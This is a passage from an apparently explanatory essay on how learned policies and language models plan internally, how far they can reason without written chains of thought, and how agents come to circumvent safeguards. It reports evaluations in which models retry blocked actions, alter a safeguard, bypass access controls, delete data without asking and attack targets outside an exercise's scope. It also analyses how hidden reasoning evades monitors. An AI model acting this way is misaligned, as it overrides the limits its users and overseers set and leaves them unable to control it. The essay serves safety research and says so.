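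They used the logit lens, which takes the activations after one layer and removes the contributions of all later layers. The network's output stage then converts the result into probabilities for each move. In one puzzle, the most probable move was first a simple capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move and, only at the end, the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the winning move appeared earlier, but another move then replaced it.

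They collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. To exclude positions beyond the network's ability, they required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

To check whether failed look-ahead was the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect. Blocking the connection from that square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

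A middle layer could sometimes have rated the correct move highly for a simpler reason than look-ahead, such as a general tendency to rate checks highly, since 76.9% of the correct moves were checks. To examine this, the researchers looked at puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Blocking the one connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead, at least through that connection, was therefore decisive in a good share of cases. In the rest, the move may have had other support.

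### A learned preference for caution

The discarded solutions were mostly aggressive. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer caution, which is usually sensible in chess. They tested this with measures from an older version of the Stockfish engine, such as how safe a player's king is. For a measure $c$, they calculated a layer's preference as

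$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the measure. Suppose that a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 60. A layer that gives each move a probability of one half has a preference of −20, while one that gives the quiet move 90% has a preference of 12. In the chess network, preferences for king safety and for reducing the opponent's threats increased in the later layers.

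They then added a vector to the activations just before the last layer, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had calculated the vector's direction from ordinary games and chosen its strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. With the vector added, the network solved 519 puzzles in that set that it had previously missed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

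The result is good evidence that the network's preference for cautious play helps to suppress solutions, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism that rejects moves the network has already found. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set for which no layer had favored the right move. Part of the vector's effect may therefore be to make play more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many solutions are sacrifices.

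The suppression did not come from a mistake in the training objective. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that produces Leela's training data, and it favored the correct move in 99.4% of them. Such positions were probably absent from training, so the network applied a habit from ordinary games to exceptions. The habit does work well overall, since the network's rating in their tournament was 2268, compared with 1670 for the moves favored just before the last layer.

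### A filter inside the policy

A single forward pass here resembles an explicit planner that generates plans and then filters them. Middle layers produce a strong option, and later layers make it less likely. A learned policy could therefore contain both forbidden options and a mechanism that rejects them, even if it has no explicit planner and its developers never designed a filter. In the earlier formula, $N$ could then be nonzero even when the rejected options are hidden.

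The comparison with safeguards on AI systems is limited because "safe" in this research means protecting the king and avoiding risky exchanges of pieces. The late layers also shift probabilities among moves rather than accepting or rejecting a finished plan, and the rejected move keeps some of its probability. In one forgotten puzzle, the network still gave the winning sacrifice a probability of 5.8%. If a policy chose actions at random according to their probabilities, and gave circumventing a safeguard a 5.8% probability in each of 20 independent situations, it would have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once. A policy that always took the most probable action would never do so in those situations.

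Developers who test only a policy's outputs can underestimate what it has worked out. A robot that always leaves its off-switch alone may never have found a way to disable it, or may find one each time and suppress it. The second robot is more dangerous because a fairly small change could lead it to disable the switch. In chess, adding one vector at one layer was enough to bring out the suppressed move in most cases. More training could have a similar effect if it rewarded the suppressed option.

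Sandmann and colleagues also recovered the forgotten solutions by running the complete Leela engine with enough tree search, although the cautious final layer made this take longer. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own forecast of the winner was more favorable after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two forecasts would have corrected its choice. An agent that tries a few actions in simulation and compares the forecasts might similarly carry out plans that its policy alone would suppress.

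In the chess results, a filter rejected good moves because it was too broad. A learned restraint on circumventing safeguards could instead be too narrow, suppressing familiar circumventions but allowing an unfamiliar one. The chess results provide no evidence about how often that would happen.

### Beyond fixed rules and small boards

The rules of chess and Sokoban never change, and both boards are small and fully visible. Each network's activations are arranged to match the board, which provides a natural place to represent a future move. Most of the evidence also comes from one architecture per game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a recurrent one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

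Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of tree searches, so it might have acquired its look-ahead by imitating search, and a chess network trained in another way might not develop it. The Sokoban network had no search results to imitate, so it is better evidence that reward alone can produce planning.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, a larger and less orderly environment. An agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in an arena of 96 × 96 squares, but it sees only a 9 × 11 window. The layout is new in every episode. The agent is a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model.

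Trained agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more prey, eaten less often and met fewer predators. A linear decoder applied to an agent's activations could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues appropriately call this behavior planning-like. The decoder did no better than chance on agents that hadn't also been trained to predict their own current position, and those agents did worse in large arenas. An agent's future position would also be predictable if it followed a habitual circuit or had a stored map of where its usual behavior leads. To distinguish planning from these possibilities, researchers would have to change the predicted destination inside the network and see whether the agent went somewhere else, as Bush and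 colleagues did in Sokoban.

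## Planning inside language models without written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each forward pass only has to produce the next one. But the right next word sometimes depends on what comes later. A poet who needs a rhyme may choose the last word of a line first and build the rest of the line around it. In latent planning, a model similarly represents a future output internally, and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it. Researchers have no grid of squares in which to look for this representation, as they would for a future move in a grid-based game.

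### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known example comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues split the model's activations into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept, and found a "rabbit" feature that influenced the line before the model wrote the word. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme instead of looking for one only when it reached the last word. According to *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the evidence places this planning at the line break, before the second line begins.

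Lindsey and colleagues then changed the model's representation of the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen recount in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that the line ended in a different word and that the words leading up to it also changed. The change in the earlier words is more important, because a model that had only stored a rhyme for later would still have written "His hunger was like a starving" and then added a word that might not fit.

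Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this experiment. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word or concept causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

Reading a future word with a probe doesn't establish either kind of planning. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the next several numbers are easy to predict, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them. In another of their examples, a model completes "The capital of Texas". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called.

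Getting around a safeguard in more than one step requires something like backward planning. For example, a robot that turns away from the corridor to press the off-switch button does so because of a tile it will cross later.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a word that the model hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. On a related task, smaller models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

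In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" activated other features that favored "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, the models got worse at writing "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models write by default.

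Although the plan covers only the next couple of words, the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" partly through intermediate features, not just directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing the other features so that only the direct effect remained. Removing the planning features then hurt performance less, and strengthening them made performance worse as often as better.

### Planning a whole line

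Rhyming couplets require a model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Then, at the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

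To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this influence. If the model had prepared the line for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to reach that rhyme from the altered line than from the original one, but it was equally likely to reach it from either. In most couplets, the model seems to write the line with little planning, detect that the end is near, and then use the first line to find the sound it needs. In a minority, a feature for a specific word became active slightly earlier and set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

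Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. The model predicts each next token of an existing text, so if it fails to predict "an", it still continues from the correct word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may reward planning more. They also found different mechanisms for different tasks, and expect planning to develop piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases. If so, a model that can't plan a couplet might still have learned to plan around an obstacle it often meets in training.

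Ma and Rui looked for the same kind of planning in three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which a model might complete with a line ending in "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. This was specific to poetry, as a probe predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from how common each token was.

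They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The rhyme depended on the last word of the first line in early layers, and on the line break from around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information. In every other model, patching at the line break had almost no effect, even though the probe had worked there, and the rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

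Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The 63% estimate is rough, since it comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. It also counts only rhymes, so by itself it shows forward planning but not whether the model adapted the rest of the line.

### How far ahead models see while they reason

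In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that write out their reasoning already have a plan when they begin. They trained probes to predict later parts of the reasoning from the model's earlier activations. On tasks where each step depends on the one before, the probes could predict the final answer only near the end of the reasoning, after the model had done the relevant calculation. Predictions of individual tokens quickly became less accurate for tokens further ahead, and the probes couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

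On some tasks, the probes did find a rough indication of the answer near the start of the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues used it to skip the written reasoning on 12% to 16% of questions in two benchmarks, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it was weaker than the answers the models gave when told to answer immediately. Probing at the start of written reasoning therefore underestimates what a model can do without writing any, because a model that is free to write its reasoning has little need to work out the answer in advance.

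All of these studies looked for one future word or answer, and finding one does not show that the model compared alternative plans. A model could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without representing a second rhyme. Even finding two candidate rhymes at the same line break would not show that the model had predicted where each would lead and kept the better one. The Sokoban network provided stronger evidence of comparison, because researchers saw two routes for the same box compete until one suppressed the other.

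### Measuring how much a model can do unwritten

Another way to study unwritten planning is to measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately. The no-reasoning time horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. Researchers fit a curve such as

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, at which the model succeeds half of the time.

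*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarizes "Think Fast", a June 2026 study they conducted with a large team. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and questions about scheming. Prompts and restrictions on the output format prevented the models from writing any reasoning before their answers. The researchers had measured how long people took on some benchmarks. For others, they ran small trials or used estimates from another language model.

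GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Extending the trend gave about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The horizon for software tasks with written reasoning had doubled about twice as fast, according to an earlier study that Ward and colleagues cite. They attribute the difference to written reasoning, which has produced most of the progress since GPT-4.

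A model with a horizon of three minutes doesn't necessarily go through the steps a person would take in that time. Some benchmarks test factual recall, and the rules language models use for arithmetic can immediately give an answer that a person would work out on paper. On the other hand, Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may put it in an unfamiliar situation. They measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning, not whether models hide their reasoning in practice.

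They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. It probably isn't enough for complex long-term scheming, but many circumventions are choices between visible options. A coding agent that can see a failing test and the file containing it doesn't need a long plan to change the test.

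### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to "Think Fast", tested the model on 37 of the benchmarks and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The earlier trend would not have reached that range until around the end of the decade. However, the improvement varied a great deal between tasks.

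| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Open-ended questions about strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |

Chess puzzles and sudoku show that a single horizon can be misleading. A strong chess move may look right because the position resembles familiar ones, and the networks described earlier solved most chess puzzles without any search program. In sudoku, a number that looks right in one square can make another square impossible to fill, so the solver has to satisfy many constraints at once. Astra's gain was smaller on sudoku than on chess, which suggests that it is still limited on such problems, although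 the accuracy figures don't show how it solved either kind of puzzle.

Tower of London is a psychological test of planning in which a person moves objects between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Astra's horizon on this benchmark alone was about 17 seconds, compared with about 1.2 minutes on chess puzzles, 1.5 minutes on sudoku and 24 minutes on competition mathematics. The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes would therefore be a poor guide to how long a plan Astra could work out to get past an unfamiliar safeguard.

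### The invented benchmarks

The overall estimate is uncertain mainly because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the collection has few long tasks. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with $k$ = 0.276. A curve this flat has the implausible implication that, without written reasoning, Astra would fail a fifth of one-minute tasks but solve 35% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

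To balance the benchmarks that Astra had almost solved, the authors added ten invented ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on each. This reduced the fitted horizon to 18.7 minutes. The result depends on the number of invented benchmarks. The table shows the median estimate when the shortest invented task takes two hours.

| Invented benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
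|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9.4 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 6.8 to 37 minutes |

A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict these zeros, so the assumption needs other evidence. The curve fitted to the real benchmarks would give Astra about 52% on two-hour tasks and 27% on 96-hour tasks. One author replied that the curve is uninformative when a model has solved most of the tasks. Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, the author argued, so it was reasonable to suppose that much longer versions exist on which it would score zero. The author agreed that the real solution was to build benchmarks with longer tasks.

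The objection is a good reason to distrust the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the invented scores. The lower end is more secure, since it stays between about 7 and 13 minutes in every row of the table. A different method, which leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary, gave 9.2 minutes. Even that is about three times the estimate for GPT-5.5, although that estimate also has a wide interval, from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

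Other evidence points to a large increase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models could. These include tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning elsewhere in its output. OpenAI considers this a problem for monitoring, because without written reasoning a monitor can inspect only the model's actions. OpenAI had no plans to let customers switch the reasoning off.

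The system card also reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. On competition mathematics, the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. At the old rate of one doubling every 373 days, that increase would have taken more than three years. The institute warned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model's training data included similar problems. All of these measurements date from September 2026.

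*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also describes a version of the extra-computation test. The experimenters added counting numbers to the prompt, which gave the network more positions at which to compute but no written reasoning. Adding 500 numbers raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. But the extra numbers barely changed performance on several benchmarks, and adding ten lowered accuracy by 14 points on questions about scheming that had numerical answers. Like the Sokoban network's gains from waiting, the improvement in mathematics doesn't show that the model compares plans.

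### Following a chain of facts

Training data is less likely to explain results on newly written questions. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that require several facts in sequence, and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times with no written reasoning. To answer one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number.

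Subramani made the question harder by replacing "Belgrade" with a description. In one version, the model first has to find the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube. Another version also replaces "the Danube" with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the hardest replaces "Ulm" with Albert Einstein's birth city.

| Starting point of the question | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
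|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The drop from 62% to 20% probably has more to do with the length of the chain than with missing knowledge, since Einstein's birthplace is well known. The 20% figure comes from only 20 attempts, four of them correct. Subramani put Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes, which is another reason not to treat a 30-minute horizon as a general measure of hidden reasoning.

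Working out the detour on the off-switch grid takes about three steps: the tile may halt the robot, the button disables the tile, and taking the longer route is better than being halted. Astra can follow chains of that length without writing anything. But each of Subramani's questions specifies the chain to follow. An agent looking for a way around a safeguard has to discover which facts to connect, and may have to try and abandon several chains first. These results are therefore better evidence that a model could hide a short, obvious circumvention than that it could search for an obscure one.

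### Running the same layers more than once

One possible explanation for the jump is a change in architecture called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes its activations through a stack of layers once per token. A transformer with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, passes them through some of the same layers several times before it produces the token. If $F$ is the repeated stack and $h_r$ is the list of activations after $r$ passes, then

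$$h_{r+1} = F(h_r).$$

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that runs each token through the same 22 layers twice. The model stores only 22 layers of weights but does about as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers. Another public model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 layers four times, so each token goes through 192 layers of computation.

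Looping could make internal search easier to learn, because an ordinary transformer must learn a separate copy of a search step for each layer that uses it. For the 20-round search of the warehouse grid, a network that ran its layers twice would need 10 copies instead of 20, and one that ran them 20 times might need only one. The Sokoban network reuses its layers, which may help explain why researchers found such a regular planning mechanism inside it.

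Looping could also help with chains of facts. Subramani suggests that a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Suppose an early layer stores the fact linking an airport to its inventor, but the model identifies the city only in a later layer. An ordinary transformer can't return to the early layer for that token, whereas a looped model can use that layer again on a second pass, this time with the name of the city.

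### What is known about Astra's architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune (2026) reported that he promised more details of the architecture later. Raschka thought it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

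Raschka doubted that looping, which reuses a model's layers, was the main reason for Astra's performance, and instead credited better training methods and data. Raschka had argued in an earlier note that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a larger model may also need to write less because it gets more right on the first attempt. Raschka also described experiments in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Those results would fit an improvement in reasoning, but they don't show how much of Astra's improvement came from looping.

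Subramani found it unsatisfying to attribute the jump to greater intelligence, because some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and combine more facts before it answers. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture was not specifically responsible for Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, and it found that this control was correlated with the ability to work without writing. But OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only that control, so it doesn't rule out an architectural cause for the unwritten ability.

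A limit of twice GPT-4's depth may also allow a much longer no-reasoning horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, by one of the researchers behind "Think Fast", cites that study's finding that about 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double a model's horizon. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the comparison doesn't indicate how much deeper Astra is than the model it outperformed.

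Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same essay, reports that experts on circuit complexity think a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict what a network can compute. Joining routes in pairs on the warehouse grid shows why. Five rounds cover up to 32 moves and ten would cover up to 1,024, so doubling the depth here makes the longest possible plan 32 times as long, provided that the network has enough parallel capacity and has learned the operation in training.

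Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also quoted in the essay, raised the concern that OpenAI could be keeping the number of passes low for now and could increase it later. One experimental model trained with up to 32 passes could use 64 when researchers ran it. Larger models have mostly used far fewer, and Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. It is still unclear whether a developer could increase the number of passes enough to make long unwritten plans practical.

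## Search that arises when a policy writes out its reasoning or acts in a loop

A language model can work out a long plan without more layers by writing down intermediate results. A network with 50 layers can perform 50 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens and each builds on the one before, it can perform up to 50,000. The text also serves as a memory, so the model can return to an option it set aside earlier.

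On the off-switch grid, a model can therefore compare the corridor with the detour in writing, so no single forward pass has to represent both. It can also write down what stands in its way and then look for something that removes it, without listing many routes. This is the constraint-based search that Wentworth described.

Writing out its reasoning also gives a model a chance to stop before it acts, which a stored response does not. For example, a model that writes that the operators use the tile to halt it may then leave the button alone.

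### Search written as text

Before developers routinely trained language models to reason at length, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) measured what search adds to one in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a model on chess and other board games until it could predict the position after a move and estimate who was winning. They then added search in two ways. In what they call external search, a tree-search program called the model to propose moves, predict the resulting positions and score them, without consulting a game engine. In internal search, the model learned to write out a search tree as text, followed by its chosen move. (This takes place in the model's output, not hidden in its activations.)

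Both methods made the model substantially stronger than when it chose a move directly, and it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a chess engine does. The same weights can therefore act as a policy without search or as most of a planner, depending on how people run them.

Current reasoning models learn to search in text with less direction, since they are not given a search tree to copy. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to produce a long chain of thought, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

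### Sampling several answers and keeping the best

A developer can also turn a policy into a search by sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. If each answer independently has a 0.02 probability of circumventing a safeguard, the chance that at least one does is 18% for 10 answers and 64% for 50. More sampling can make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on how the scorer ranks circumventions. If they always score highest, the system picks one 64% of the time with 50 answers. If the scores are unrelated to whether an answer is a circumvention, the figure stays at 2% however many answers are compared. If circumventions always rank last, the system picks one only when every answer is a circumvention, which happens 0.04% of the time with just two answers. A scorer that checks only whether a task is finished will tend to favor circumventions when a safeguard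 blocks the task.

A policy that rarely proposes circumventions still has an advantage over an explicit planner, because a filter has far fewer of them to catch. Fifty of its answers contain one forbidden answer on average. If the filter misses 1% of forbidden answers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%, compared with 63% for the planner with 100 forbidden plans at the top of its ranking. The policy would have to produce 5,000 answers for the risk to reach 63%.

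### Trying again after a block

An agent that acts, sees the result and acts again doesn't need a separate scorer, because the results rule out the attempts that fail. When a safeguard blocks the task, the attempts that respect the safeguard fail.

Suppose that on each attempt an agent circumvents the safeguard with probability $p$, finishes the task by legitimate means with probability $g$, and gives up or asks for help with probability $s$. Otherwise it tries again. The chance that the run ends in a circumvention is

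$$\frac{p}{p+g+s}.$$

With $p$ = 0.02 and a 38% chance of legitimate success on each attempt, an agent that never gives up circumvents the safeguard in 5% of runs. If the task has no legitimate solution, the agent circumvents the safeguard in every run, after 50 attempts on average. An 18% chance of giving up on each attempt would reduce that rate from 100% to 10%. Making an agent more willing to stop can therefore protect a safeguard even if its chance of circumventing the safeguard on any one attempt stays the same.

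An agent that acts in a loop can get past a safeguard without comparing plans. For example, a robot with no written reasoning and no internal search can run into a locked door, move away, and happen to press a button that opens it.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but a model's circumventions can cluster in particular situations, as a filter's misses do. Suppose the model circumvents safeguards 20% of the time in one situation out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one circumvention in 50 attempts at a randomly chosen task is only 10%, because repeated attempts make a circumvention almost certain in the first situation but make no difference in the other nine.

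Attempts within one run also affect each other, since the agent can see what it has already tried. A clear refusal may make it stop, or it may run out of permitted options and try prohibited ones. If the chance of a circumvention is 0.1% on the first attempt and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, it reaches 5% on the fiftieth attempt, and the chance of at least one circumvention in those fifty attempts is about 73%. A developer who tested only first attempts would measure a rate of only 0.1%.

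### A search built around a model that has no goals

Veedrac (2022) argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that a system like this could become dangerous even if the model inside it had no goals. Veedrac imagines a text-prediction model that can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought in a forward pass. It has no memory between uses, no goals of its own and no reason to plan.

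A language model's owner asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The program is a crude agent. The model proposed it because it was a good answer to the question, not because the model had a goal of becoming an agent.

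In the story, the owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if it were run. The output of one call to the model identifies poor coordination among the calls and suggests tracking the remaining time. Other calls add error handling and a shared database, until the collection of programs is improving itself. The search takes place outside the model, which is no smarter than before.

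Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, which puts dangerous actions within reach, and that agents are only the most convenient way to carry out those actions. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests getting another model and calling that one. This is the nearest unblocked strategy pattern, even though nobody built the system as a planner.

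One commenter replied that a model isn't confined to a single forward pass, because it can write down information for later passes to use. Veedrac answered that this was the right direction but not enough, because training on ordinary text would do little to encourage the habit. The model would also need some reason to use its output that way. Developers have since supplied one by rewarding models for solving problems through long written reasoning.

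Another commenter predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Coding agents now routinely run the commands they write, usually after a permission check or a check by a reviewing model.

A third objection was that planning and acting are not as separate as the essay implies, since an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac replied that the essay was about a kind of optimization that includes the ability to produce a good next action given what has happened so far, which is different from being the agent that acts. On this reading, a learned policy already has most of what a dangerous agent needs, and running it in a simple loop provides the rest.

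Veedrac was right that a simple loop can turn a policy into a search. The claim that greater ability brings danger is harder to test. A commenter pointed out that some highly optimized outputs are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac agreed, but attributed this to the narrow range of possible answers. A system that can run arbitrary code has far more ways to get around a safeguard than one that can return only a number.

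Developers have trained today's agents to finish tasks, so the agents' behavior can't show whether a model without goals would act as in the story. It does provide evidence on whether more capable models get around restrictions more often.

### How often agents work around restrictions

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several situations where a restriction blocked the model's task. It ran most of these tests without the additional safeguards in its products.

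| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model has just blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| The working environment has denied access or shown a warning | 64% | 19% |
| An off-limits shortcut is available in an extremely hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial tasks in workplace applications, restrictions circumvented | 0.4% | 0% |

The first three rows give results at maximum reasoning effort. After the reviewing model blocked an action, most of Sol's failures were attempts to do much the same thing again, although the message had told it not to. Sol exploited weaknesses in the review system in only 0.3% of cases. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them.

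Sol's rate ranges from 0.4% to 64%, so no single value of $p$ could describe it. Part of the difference probably comes from how clearly the restriction is stated. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

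In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the scope of the exercise in its written reasoning, but often went beyond it anyway. It also often considered whether the environment was simulated, which it was, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behavior.

Ordinary work gives a better idea of how often serious cases arise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had both models redo that turn, and used another language model to simulate their tools' responses. Astra received 34 serious flags, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one in 740. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two models had the same underlying rate.

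A serious flag means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behavior and would strongly object to it. This includes behavior other than circumvention, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI's examples include Astra altering a safeguard that blocked a change the user had requested, and getting past an application's access controls after it was denied access through the normal route. OpenAI attributes most such behavior in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

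The replay has weaknesses as a comparison. Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model wrote this, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulated tools were fairly convincing. A judge that had to pick the original run from a pair chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Also, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' written reasoning, so a model that wrote less about what it was doing might draw fewer flags for the same actions.

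Even so, the results count against a simple reading of Veedrac's argument, in which greater ability leads to more circumvention. Astra is the more capable model, but it circumvented restrictions less often in every row of the table. It had also received more training in staying within its authority. A more capable model can circumvent restrictions in more ways, but training influences how often it does so.

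### Unintended actions outside the laboratory

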